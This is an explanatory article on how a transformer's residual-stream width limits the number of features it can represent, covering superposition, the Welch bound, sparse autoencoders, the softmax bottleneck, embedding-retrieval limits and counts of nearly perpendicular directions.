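# The width of a language model's activation space and how many features it can hold

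## The residual stream, its width, and what counts as a feature

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token, a word or fragment of a word, in the text it processes. Each layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it. Researchers call the vector the residual stream, and the number of entries in it is the model's width. Large open models have a width of several thousand.

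Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, believe that the residual stream records many more properties of a text than it has entries. They disagree about how many more and whether width sets the limit.

### From token to vector

A tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model's embedding matrix is a table with a row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's row becomes the starting value of its residual stream. The number d is the width, which papers also call the hidden size or model dimension.

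Every layer then makes two changes. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. If x is the vector that arrives at a layer, the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes the two changes as additions:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention term also depends on the vectors of other tokens, which the shorthand leaves out. Neither step overwrites x, so at any depth the residual stream is the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it the same way. The description goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, who called the stream a communication channel because it does no processing and layers affect one another only through it. What one layer adds stays in the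 stream until another layer adds its negative, and they saw hints that some neurons do this.

"Reading" the stream means taking dot products with it. In the simplest design, each neuron in an MLP computes the dot product of its d input weights with x, then applies a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then "writes" to the stream by multiplying a second vector of d numbers by the result and adding the product to the stream. An attention head projects each token's vector down to perhaps 128 numbers, takes a weighted average of these over the tokens, projects the average back up to d numbers, and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model computes the score of each possible next token with one dot product.

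The width d stays the same through the whole network because each block adds its output to the residual stream. Addition requires vectors with the same number of entries, so every block has to return d numbers, whatever sizes it uses internally.

These equations omit normalisation, a step that rescales the vector before it enters each block. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats this step as approximately a linear map plus a constant for a fixed input, and most mathematical work on features uses the same simplification.

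Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the residual stream, rotate all the matrices that read from and write to it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Individual coordinates therefore need not represent anything, so researchers look for meaning in directions instead.

### Width and the other sizes of a model

Several other numbers are easy to confuse with d. *Reviser* (2026) lists them alongside d for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Its residual stream has d = 5,120 entries. Each MLP has a width of 27,648 neurons, and each layer has 40 attention heads of size 128. The vocabulary has 152,064 entries. The whole model has about 32 billion parameters, or learned weights.

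The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are MLP neurons writing to it. Elhage and colleagues gave four neurons per stream dimension as typical for one MLP layer. In Qwen2.5-32B the ratio is 5.4, and its 64 layers together have about 1.77 million neurons, or about 345 per stream dimension.

The number and size of a model's attention heads don't determine its width either. Qwen2.5-32B has 40 heads of size 128, which multiply to its width of 5,120, but this is a design choice. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its larger model has 128 query heads of size 512, which multiply to 65,536, about nine times its width.

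Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer holds hundreds of small MLPs and a router picks a few of them for each token. Developers can increase the parameter count by adding experts, without changing the width d. The table shows this with figures from *Reviser*, *DeepSeek-V4*, the later report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and the model cards *Kimi K2 Thinking* and *Kimi K3*, which describe two open models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

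| Model | Width d | Layers | MLP width | Parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 28 | 18,944 | about 7 billion | *Reviser* |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 64 | 27,648 | about 32 billion | *Reviser* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 43 | 2,048 per expert | 284 billion | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5,120 | 40 | 2,304 per expert | 552 billion | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
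| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7,168 | 61 | 2,048 per expert | 1 trillion | *Kimi K2 Thinking* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 61 | 3,072 per expert | 1.6 trillion | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | 93 | 3,072 per expert | 2.8 trillion | *Kimi K3* |

The commonly quoted widths of earlier models are 768 for GPT-2 small, 12,288 for GPT-3, 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B and 7,168 for DeepSeek-V3. Kimi K3 has forty times the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter Llama but a narrower stream.

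Two of the newest designs depart from the plain additive stream. DeepSeek-V4 widens the stream between its layers by a factor of four. In Kimi K3, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), each block takes a weighted combination of up to nine stored vectors (the embedding, summaries of earlier groups of layers and the current partial sum) instead of one running total. Each vector still has 7,168 entries.

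The table leaves out the leading closed models because no figures are available for them. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, note that most commercial providers do not release such details. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) examines 21 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, and says their exact architectures are private.

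### Features, directions and overlap

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". This definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it hard to give a satisfactory one in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They considered three definitions and wrote with the third in mind, which says that a feature is a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They advised against settling on a definition early. Without a precise definition, any count of features is also imprecise.

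Most of the theory rests on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each feature has a direction, a vector of length 1 in the space of activations, and that an activation is approximately the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_N v_N

Here N is the number of features, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation is a linear function of the strengths, but the model's computation of a strength from the text, such as that of a "this is French" feature, can be arbitrarily complicated. Familiar evidence for linear representation comes from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting the vector for "man" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

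A stream with only two entries is enough to show how this works. Let the direction for "in French" be v₁ = (1, 0) and the direction for "about food" be v₂ = (0.28, 0.96). Both have length 1. Their overlap, written ε, is the absolute value of their dot product, here 0.28; perpendicular directions have an overlap of 0. Suppose that the text is a French recipe and that earlier layers write the French feature with strength 3 and the food feature with strength 2:

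x = 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.28, 0.96) = (3.56, 1.92)

A later layer that takes the dot product of x with v₁ gets 3.56 when the French feature's true strength is 3. The extra 0.56 is interference from the food feature, equal to its strength times the overlap (2 × 0.28). On an English recipe, the same dot product would give 0.56 even though the French feature is absent.

With only two features, the layer can recover the 3 by taking a dot product with (1, −0.29), which is almost exactly perpendicular to v₂. This no longer works if a third feature shares the same two entries, because no fixed set of dot products can recover three independent strengths from two numbers.

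In general, a linear readout of feature i along its own direction gives

vᵢ · x = fᵢ + Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ) fⱼ, with the sum over all j other than i,

plus whatever the linear hypothesis fails to capture. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, call the parts signal, cross-talk and residual. The allowed error in such a reading is η, so a reader who tolerates η = 0.5 would reject the 3.56 above. Readers who go to the sources should watch the letters: in the survey d counts features and m is the width, while *Toy Models of Superposition* uses n and m.

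Absent features contribute nothing to the sum, so interference depends on how many features are present together. This number is k, and sparsity is the assumption that k is small compared with N. Shi and colleagues show why sparsity matters with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength t, the dot products of x with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the reading is exact. If all three features are active with equal strength, their vectors cancel and x is zero, just as it is when no feature is active, so no method of reading x can distinguish the two cases.

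Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress synthetic features and rebuild them. When the features were usually active, a network with two dimensions and five features represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it represented more than two, in overlapping directions. Networks without a ReLU at the output never did this. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear which results carry over from these very simple networks to real ones.

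Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but this is weaker evidence of overlapping directions than it may seem. Shi and colleagues take two features, each on its own neuron, and rotate the pair of directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features do not interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define the term by directions. They also require a single method of reading to recover every feature to a stated accuracy, so overlapping directions that cannot be read back do not count.

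The research note *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports a direct observation of interference in a trained one-layer transformer with a width of 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 and 2.9 million parameters. Among the direct connections from the token "IN" to possible next tokens, the largest favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that connection has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. If each pair of tokens had its own weight, we would not expect training to make this one large. But all the pairs share 256 dimensions, so the unwanted connection is plausibly a by-product of useful ones.

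### Sparse autoencoders and the puzzle of the count

In a toy model the experimenter chooses the features. In a real one nobody has the list, and the most common tool for drawing one up is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that researchers train on a large collection of recorded activations. It contains a dictionary of M directions, with M usually much larger than d. For each activation x it computes M dot products, adds an offset to each and applies a ReLU or a similar cut-off, which leaves most of the results at zero:

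zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of dictionary directions uᵢ plus a constant c:

x̂ = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + z_M u_M + c

Training adjusts e, b, u and c to make the squared distance between x and x̂ small while keeping few of the z active. The original form does this with a penalty on the sum of the z. The u have a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the z and lengthening the u to compensate. A common variant instead keeps only the largest few z. The data has no labels, so researchers name the entries after training. They look at the passages on which entry i is most active, and if these have something in common, such as legal language, they name the entry after it.

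Each entry in the dictionary, called a latent, is only a candidate feature. Researchers choose the number of entries, M, before training, so a dictionary with a million entries doesn't mean they have discovered a million features. Shi and colleagues report that a sparse autoencoder can score well on standard tests while splitting one of the model's features into several latents. They also cite Korznikov and colleagues, who found that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests.

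The residual stream of a large model has thousands of dimensions, and a space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. The largest dictionaries contain millions of latents. Even if only one in a hundred of these corresponded to something the model represents, the features would outnumber the dimensions.

Researchers disagree about what width limits partly because "capacity" can refer to different quantities. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven, with different assumptions about the inputs and how features are read. The arguments fall into five views. The first is that features must share a fixed number of dimensions, d. The second is that features can use nearly perpendicular directions, and the number of these that fit grows exponentially with d for any fixed overlap ε. The third is that the limit applies to k, the number of features active at once, and that the total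 number of features, N, is secondary. The fourth is that storing features requires little width, but width limits how many new features a layer can compute from them. The fifth is that counting single directions may give the wrong number, because some features may occupy several dimensions or lie along a curve.

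## The view that width sets a fixed budget of dimensions

An activation space of width d has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so the strictest view treats d as a fixed budget that only a wider space would increase. A model can use one dimension for each of d features, or it can represent more features by dividing the same d dimensions among them, which introduces errors in reading them.

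### The overlap that extra features force

Shi and colleagues derive the smallest possible total overlap among N directions of length 1 in d dimensions, where N is larger than d. They use the eigenvalues of a square table G, whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product vᵢ · vⱼ. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to N. At most d of them are nonzero, because the directions span at most d dimensions. The squares of d numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum when the numbers are equal, here N/d each, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least d × (N/d)² = N²/d.

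In a symmetric table, the squared eigenvalues have the same sum as the squared entries. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal leaves only the overlaps:

Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ)² ≥ N²/d − N = N(N − d)/d, with the sum over all ordered pairs i ≠ j.

There are N(N − 1) such pairs, and the largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average one. The worst pair therefore has an overlap of at least

ε ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1))),

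which is the Welch bound, from 1974. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane meet both bounds exactly. With N = 3 and d = 2 the total must be at least 1.5, and the six ordered pairs contribute 0.25 each.

With a width of d = 8,192 and N = 1 million features, the largest overlap between two features must be at least 0.011, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.4 degrees. Each feature's squared overlaps with the other 999,999 add up to at least 121 on average. If all the features vary independently and by the same amount, the variance of the interference in a feature's reading is therefore, on average, at least 121 times the variance of the signal.

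The Welch bound is a lower limit on the worst overlap and puts no ceiling on N. It never rises above 1/√d, about 0.01105 here, even for a billion features. It doesn't give the number of directions that fit at a given overlap, which grows exponentially with d. The case for a fixed budget depends on the total overlap.

### What a linear readout must lose

Reading each feature along its own direction may not be the best choice. In the French recipe example, reading along a slightly tilted direction removed the interference completely. So the argument for a fixed budget requires a limit that covers every linear readout, which Shi and colleagues give.

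Put the N strengths into a list f, and let V be the table with the N directions as its columns, so that the stream is x = Vf. A linear readout multiplies x by some other table R and gets the estimates RVf. For these to be right for every f, the product RV would have to be the identity table, which has rank N. But RV passes through only d numbers, so its rank is at most d. The closest table of rank d still differs from the identity by N − d, measured as the sum of squared differences between entries. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², then

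expected squared error, summed over all features ≥ σ²(N − d).

Guessing each feature's average without using the stream gives a loss of σ²N. The stream's d entries can therefore reduce the loss by at most σ²d, the variance of d features, however the model arranges its directions.

With a million features and a width of 8,192, the best linear readout explains 0.8% of the total variance and leaves 991,808 features' worth unexplained. Plain dot products with the features' own directions do much worse, with an error of at least 121 million features' worth of variance, because the interference is much larger than the signal. If the directions are spread evenly and the strengths average zero, the best readout is the same dot products multiplied by 0.008, which is close to guessing the average every time.

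### Fractions of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned the budget into a share for each feature. Let wᵢ be the vector along which the model writes feature i, of any length. The feature's share is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², with the sum over all j, including i.

A feature perpendicular to all the others has a share of 1, and overlaps reduce it. Two features that point in opposite directions get 1/2 each, three spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane get 2/3 each, and five in a pentagon get 2/5 each. In all three arrangements, the shares add up to the number of dimensions in use. Shi and colleagues point out that features in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues clustered at these fractions.

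The sum of the Cᵢ can never exceed d. If P is the projection onto the row space of G, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Cᵢ ≤ Pᵢᵢ for every feature. The diagonal of P adds up to the rank of G, which is at most d. So a million features in 8,192 dimensions get at most about 0.008 of a dimension each on average. This matches the earlier 0.8% because, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between a feature's true strength and its reading along its own direction.

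Scherlis and colleagues then asked how training would divide the budget. Their toy network had d neurons, each of which squared its input, and was trained to reproduce a sum of the squares of N independent features, each weighted by its importance. At the optimum, features that share dimensions have the same marginal value, meaning that giving any one of them slightly more capacity would reduce the error by the same amount. Features with a higher marginal value each get a whole dimension, and features with a lower one get none.

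Whether any features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, a measure of how much of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. At 3 or below, sharing never helps in this model, so the network gives each of the d most important features its own dimension and drops the rest. Above 3, features within a certain range of importance share dimensions. A feature that is present with probability p, and uniformly distributed around zero when present, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.01 the kurtosis is 180, and the features that share can differ in importance by a factor of about 90.

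The exact thresholds apply only to this quadratic model, but simulations with six features, three neurons and two other activation functions showed the same general pattern. Dense features switched abruptly from ignored to fully represented, while sparse features made the transition gradually. In these models, width therefore sets a fixed budget for dense features, with d dimensions holding d features.

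### A model may leave most features out

A model's features don't have to overlap just because text has millions of properties and the model has only thousands of dimensions. All the bounds above apply to the features that the model represents, which may be a small fraction of those properties. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, by Lawrence Chan, gives the example of a world with 10 million features and a model of width 10,000 that represents only 10 of them. With N = 10, every feature could be perpendicular to the others, leaving 9,990 dimensions unused, and a suitable linear map would recover all ten. If the model represented a million of the 10 million, no such map would exist.

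A defender of the fixed budget can use this to argue that, although language has millions of properties, a trained model represents only the few thousand most useful ones, just as the toy network of Scherlis and colleagues keeps only the most useful dense features. The mathematics can't rule that out, so settling the question takes evidence about what real models represent. Chan himself doesn't defend the fixed budget. He expects superposition to cause a substantial part of the mixed responses seen in single neurons, and he wanted to keep the observation of those responses separate from superposition as a proposed explanation for them.

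### The softmax bottleneck

The readout at a language model's output is linear, since each token's score is the dot product of the final vector with that token's output vector. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) shows how this limits a model's predictions. The true log-probabilities of the next token can be written as a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every token. The model's own table of scores is the product of a table with d columns and a table with d rows, so its rank is at most d. Adding a different constant to each row doesn't change the softmax probabilities, and it changes the rank by at most one. So if d is smaller than the rank of the true table minus one, the model must get the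 probabilities wrong in at least one context, however powerful the network below the last layer is.

Whether this matters depends on the rank of real language, which nobody can measure directly. Yang and colleagues hypothesized that it is high. They argued that if it were low, a few hundred basic meanings would have to generate all others by weighted addition, and that linguists know of no such set.

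"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" also tested averaging several softmax distributions as a remedy, since the logarithm of such an average can have a rank above the width d. On Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus, this lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. These 2017 results are for recurrent networks, an older design, with widths of a few hundred. Transformers are now more than ten times wider, but their vocabularies are still much larger than their width. The scores of Qwen2.5-32B, for example, can reach at most 3.4% of full rank (5,120 out of 152,064).

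Later work looked for visible damage, such as a token that can never be the model's top prediction. Suppose that the width is 1 and three tokens have the output values −1, 0.2 and 1. The third token scores highest when the final value is positive, and the first when it is negative, so the middle token is never the top prediction. The same happens at any width to a token whose output vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, because its score is then the same average of their scores. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez state in the title of their 2022 paper, which *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites, that such tokens can exist "in theory but rarely in practice".

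Another possible symptom is saturation, in which a small model stops improving, or gets worse, late in training. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, Villemonte de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) studies saturation as a consequence of the softmax bottleneck. If that explanation is right, the limit would mainly affect narrow models.

The theorem concerns an exact match in every context, and a table of rank 5,120 may be close enough to the true one for most purposes. The theorem also applies only to the final scores. Earlier layers can read the stream through nonlinear neurons, so the theorem does not cap the number of features stored there.

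### The sets that a search vector can pick out

Search engines are a second practical case. Many of them represent each document and each query as a single vector, called an embedding, and return the documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query vector. This resembles reading features from a stream. The query vector corresponds to the activation, the document vectors to the readout directions, and the relevant documents to the active features.

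If every possible subset of the documents had to be the answer to some query, width would set an almost exact budget. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) cites an argument from Radon's theorem that with more than d + 1 documents in d dimensions, some subsets cannot be the answer to any query. For example, given four points in a plane, either one lies in the triangle formed by the other three, or the four can be joined in two pairs by line segments that cross. In both cases, the points can be divided into two groups that no straight line separates.

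Searchers usually want short lists, however. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how wide the vectors must be if every set of r documents, out of n, is to be the answer to some query. They required a safety margin, so that each relevant document scores at least 2γ higher than any irrelevant one. The query vectors for two different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives

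number of sets of r documents ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, d must be at least 12 for sets of two, 52 for sets of ten, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. This minimum grows almost in proportion to the size of the set, but only with the logarithm of the number of documents.

Real requirements could be much higher than these minimums. Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, with no language involved, and recorded the number of documents at which some pair of documents became unreachable. From results at small widths, they extrapolated to about 4 million documents at a width of 1,024 and 250 million at 4,096. These estimates extend far beyond the widths tested, and they are based on the best solutions the optimiser found, though better ones may exist.

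They also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents about what people like and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X". Each query has two correct answers, and together the queries cover nearly all pairs from a group of 46 documents. The leading embedding models of 2025, with widths of 1,024 to 4,096, returned at most about 20% of the correct documents in their first 100 results.

Weller and colleagues also found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46 documents when the vectors are optimised directly. Models with hundreds of times that width failed on the same 46. Something other than a shortage of dimensions must therefore have caused those failures, even though they look like strong evidence for a width limit and performance did improve with width.

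Two replies from 2026 strengthen this reading. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) draws on a 1985 result that 2r + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve every set of r documents from a corpus of any size, if the margin can be arbitrarily small. Five dimensions would therefore be enough for all pairs. But for a million documents, this construction guarantees a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, which is far too small to use. Bangachev and colleagues therefore worked out the width needed for the largest possible margin, which is about 1/(2√r). That width is proportional to r log(n/r), where n is the number of documents, so even with the largest margin a corpus can grow enormously with little extra width.

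Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, tested existing document vectors on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They kept the document vectors fixed and searched directly for the best query vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these query vectors could retrieve over 95% of the correct documents, even with a small model of width 768. The query vectors that trained models produced rarely retrieved more than 50%. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned model of width 2,560 answered its training queries perfectly but scored 6.8% on new ones, although the answers came from the same 46 documents. The main exception to the 95% result was a medical dataset in which a typical query has 529 correct documents. A single dataset is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the theoretical prediction that width limits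 retrieval when queries have many correct documents.

### What the bounds assume

The main reply to the fixed-budget view is that its bounds apply to features that are often active, or to readers that use only linear operations. But sparsity alone doesn't help a linear reader. Shi and colleagues show this with two features that share a single dimension. Each is independently present with probability p, and the stream holds x = f₁ − f₂. The best linear estimate explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however small p is. A reader that applies a ReLU to x and to −x makes a mistake only when both features are present, so it explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or 99% when p is 0.01.

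The same happens on a larger scale. Suppose that a million features have directions spread evenly over 8,192 dimensions, and that exactly 100 of them are active, each with strength 1. If the overlaps have random signs, the interference in each dot product is typically about 0.11. The squared error summed over all million features is about 12,100, compared with only 100 for guessing that every feature is absent, so the readout is useless by that measure. But nearly all of the error comes from small false readings for absent features, and the active features read close to 1. A cut-off at 0.5, which is a nonlinear step, would remove almost all of the false readings.

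The limit still holds for dense features, whatever method is used to read them. A million independent yes/no features, each present half of the time, take a million bits to record. Shi and colleagues note that a vector with limited precision has only a finite number of distinguishable states. A vector with 8,192 entries of 16 bits each can hold at most 131,072 bits, so no method could recover the million features from it. If only 100 of the million are present at once, specifying which ones takes about 1,470 bits.

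## The view that nearly perpendicular directions make room for far more features

The number of directions that fit with overlaps no larger than a fixed ε grows exponentially with the width d. This is the usual explanation of how a residual stream with a few thousand entries could represent millions of features. It assumes that enough directions with small overlaps exist, which is a matter of geometry, and that networks learn to use them when features are sparse, which Elhage and colleagues tested on toy networks.

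### What the toy networks learned

Elhage and colleagues generated random lists of N feature strengths. Each strength was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed a list f to d numbers by computing x = Vf, where V is a table with one column vᵢ for each feature. It then tried to rebuild the list by reading x along the same columns:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(vᵢ · x + bᵢ)

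Training adjusted the columns and the offsets bᵢ to reduce the squared errors (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)², each weighted by its feature's importance. The columns could have any length, so the network could drop a feature by shrinking its column to zero.

With five features and two dimensions, the network represented two features when none was sparse. When each feature was absent from 80% of the inputs, it represented four, in two pairs at right angles to each other. The two features in each pair pointed in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, the network represented all five, and their directions formed a regular pentagon.

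With a ReLU, two opposite features interfere only when both are active. With five features, two or more are active on 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity, but on only 8% at 90%. As features become less likely to be active together, the network gains more from representing an extra feature than it loses to interference.

The pentagon also produces errors when only one feature is active. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, so a feature of strength 1 causes false readings of 0.31 for its two neighbours. The networks reduced these readings with slightly negative offsets and lengthened the columns to make up for the lost signal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calculates that if two neighbours were active together, each would read 1.31 instead of 1.

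The regular shapes arise because minimising the error is similar to the Thomson problem in chemistry, which is to find how charges that repel each other will spread out on a sphere. The similarity holds when features are very sparse, so that nearly all of the error comes from inputs with a single active feature, and the represented features have columns of length 1 and zero offsets.

In a larger network, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the features divided into small groups, each in its own perpendicular subspace. The groups included opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra (four features in three dimensions) and square antiprisms (eight features in three dimensions). Features in different groups did not interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that this structure was partly specific to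 their toy model.

Less uniform features distorted the shapes. When one feature in the pentagon was active more often than the others, their directions moved away from it. When that feature was rare enough, the network dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposite pairs. Features that tended to occur together ended up at right angles if there was room, while features that never occurred together could overlap, with negative dot products where possible. Overlap between two features does little harm if they are never active at the same time, so there is no benefit to keeping all pairs equally far apart.

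In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network on a larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks represented only some of the features, and the columns for the rest were close to zero, even though all the features had the same statistics. Wider networks represented more features, and once the networks were wide enough, every feature had a column of substantial length. At every width, the number of represented features exceeded d.

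Guo and colleagues predicted these results without working out any shapes. They treated the interference as random noise with about the variance that random directions would produce, and their predictions were close to the behaviour of the trained networks. Random directions are therefore a reasonable first model of a large space with independent features.

### Why random directions are almost perpendicular

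Take two random vectors u and v of length 1. Rotating the whole space doesn't change their dot product, so let u point along the first axis. The dot product is then simply the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square is 1/d on average. The typical overlap, in the sense of a root mean square, is therefore

typical overlap = 1/√d.

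The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.71 in a plane, 0.036 in 768 dimensions and 0.011 in 8,192. Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, sampled 1,000 random vectors in each of several spaces with 2 to 1,024 dimensions, and the dot products clustered more closely around zero as the number of dimensions grew. Luisto calls 1/√d the expected value of the dot product, but strictly the expected value is zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely.

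Some pairs of directions can overlap heavily even when the typical overlap is small. The LessWrong forum post *binary encoding as a simple explicit construction* gives an example. Each feature gets a number written with d binary digits, one per dimension, and replacing every 1 with +1/√d and every 0 with −1/√d gives the feature's direction. In 8,192 dimensions this produces 2^8192 directions, and two picked at random typically overlap by 0.011. But each direction overlaps by 0.9998 with the 8,192 others whose numbers differ from its own in a single digit, so a model could hardly tell those features apart.

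### How many directions are certain to fit

A guarantee for every pair requires a bound on how often exceptions occur. Choose N directions by tossing a coin for each entry, which becomes +1/√d or −1/√d. The dot product of two such directions is the average of d independent values of +1 or −1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits the chance that it is far from zero:

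P(|u · v| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

There are fewer than N²/2 pairs. The chance that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances, a step known as the union bound:

P(some pair overlaps by ε or more) < (N²/2) × 2 exp(−dε²/2) = N² exp(−dε²/2)

If the right-hand side is 1 or less, there is some chance that no pair fails, so at least one arrangement without a failure must exist. This holds for N up to

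N = exp(dε²/4).

Doubling the width squares the number of nearly perpendicular directions the formula gives, and doubling the permitted overlap, ε, raises it to the fourth power. At a width of 8,192, the number is about 170 for ε = 0.05, 8 × 10⁸ for ε = 0.1 and 4 × 10³⁵ for ε = 0.2.

The figure of 170 is far below the 8,192 exactly perpendicular directions that the same space contains. It is low because the argument assumes that the directions are chosen at random and requires every pair to stay within the overlap limit. At ε = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that a random pair fails at no more than about 1 in 14,000, and 170 directions form about 14,000 pairs. Beyond that point, the argument can no longer rule out a failure in a random set, but it does not limit the size of a set chosen more carefully.

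The guarantee is weak, because a small change to the procedure gives a much stronger one. The change is to choose the directions one at a time and reject any candidate that overlaps an earlier choice by ε or more. Each accepted direction rules out at most a fraction 2 exp(−dε²/2) of all candidates, so some candidate remains until N reaches at least ½ exp(dε²/2). Apart from the factor of ½, this is the square of the earlier number.

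| Permitted overlap ε | All chosen at once | Chosen one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 170 | 14,000 |
| 0.1 | 8 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.2 | 4 × 10³⁵ | 7 × 10⁷⁰ |

Both columns give lower limits on how many directions fit when d = 8,192. Useful upper limits are harder to find. Luisto tried dividing the surface area of the sphere by the area that each direction needs to itself. In 768 dimensions with ε = 0.1, this gives an upper limit of about 10¹³⁴ directions. But the method is too loose to be useful, because with ε = 0 it gives about 10¹¹⁷ when the correct answer is 768. Finding the exact maximum is an unsolved problem, closely related to packing spheres in high dimensions. Luisto estimated from simulations that between a thousand and a hundred thousand directions are achievable in practice in 768 dimensions with ε = 0.1, whereas the formula exp(dε²/4) guarantees 7.

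### Ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions

*how much superposition is there*, a LessWrong post from 2026, starts with a given number of random directions and measures how much they overlap. It finds each direction's largest overlap with any other, then averages these values. By this measure, 10 trillion random directions overlap less in 8,192 dimensions than 100,000 do in 768, the width of GPT-2 small. The post treats 10 trillion as a generous upper limit on the number of concepts, since it is about one for every token of a typical training text.

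The mathematics above explains the result. A given direction has N − 1 others around it, and the expected number that overlap it by ε or more is at most about 2N exp(−dε²/2). This falls to around 1 when

ε ≈ √(2 ln N / d),

which is roughly the overlap with its nearest neighbour. The formula gives 0.085 for the 10 trillion directions and 0.17 for the 100,000. The larger set has a hundred million times as many directions, but the logarithm of N is only 2.6 times as large, while the width is almost 11 times as large.

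The calculation was meant to check whether the features in a synthetic test for sparse autoencoders overlapped enough to be realistic. The test had about 16,000 features in 768 dimensions, with an average nearest-neighbour overlap of 0.14, about the same as for a billion random directions in 2,048 dimensions.

The nearest-neighbour figure describes a typical direction, and some pairs in the set will be much closer. With about N²/2 pairs instead of N neighbours, the largest overlap in the whole set is about

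ε ≈ √(4 ln N / d),

which is the union-bound formula solved for ε. It gives 0.12 for the 10 trillion directions and 0.24 for the 100,000, so the comparison comes out the same way. The close pairs are rare, however. Generating twice as many random directions as necessary and discarding the offenders brings the worst overlap down to about √(2 ln N / d). Luisto's simulations used this method, dropping half of the vectors they generated.

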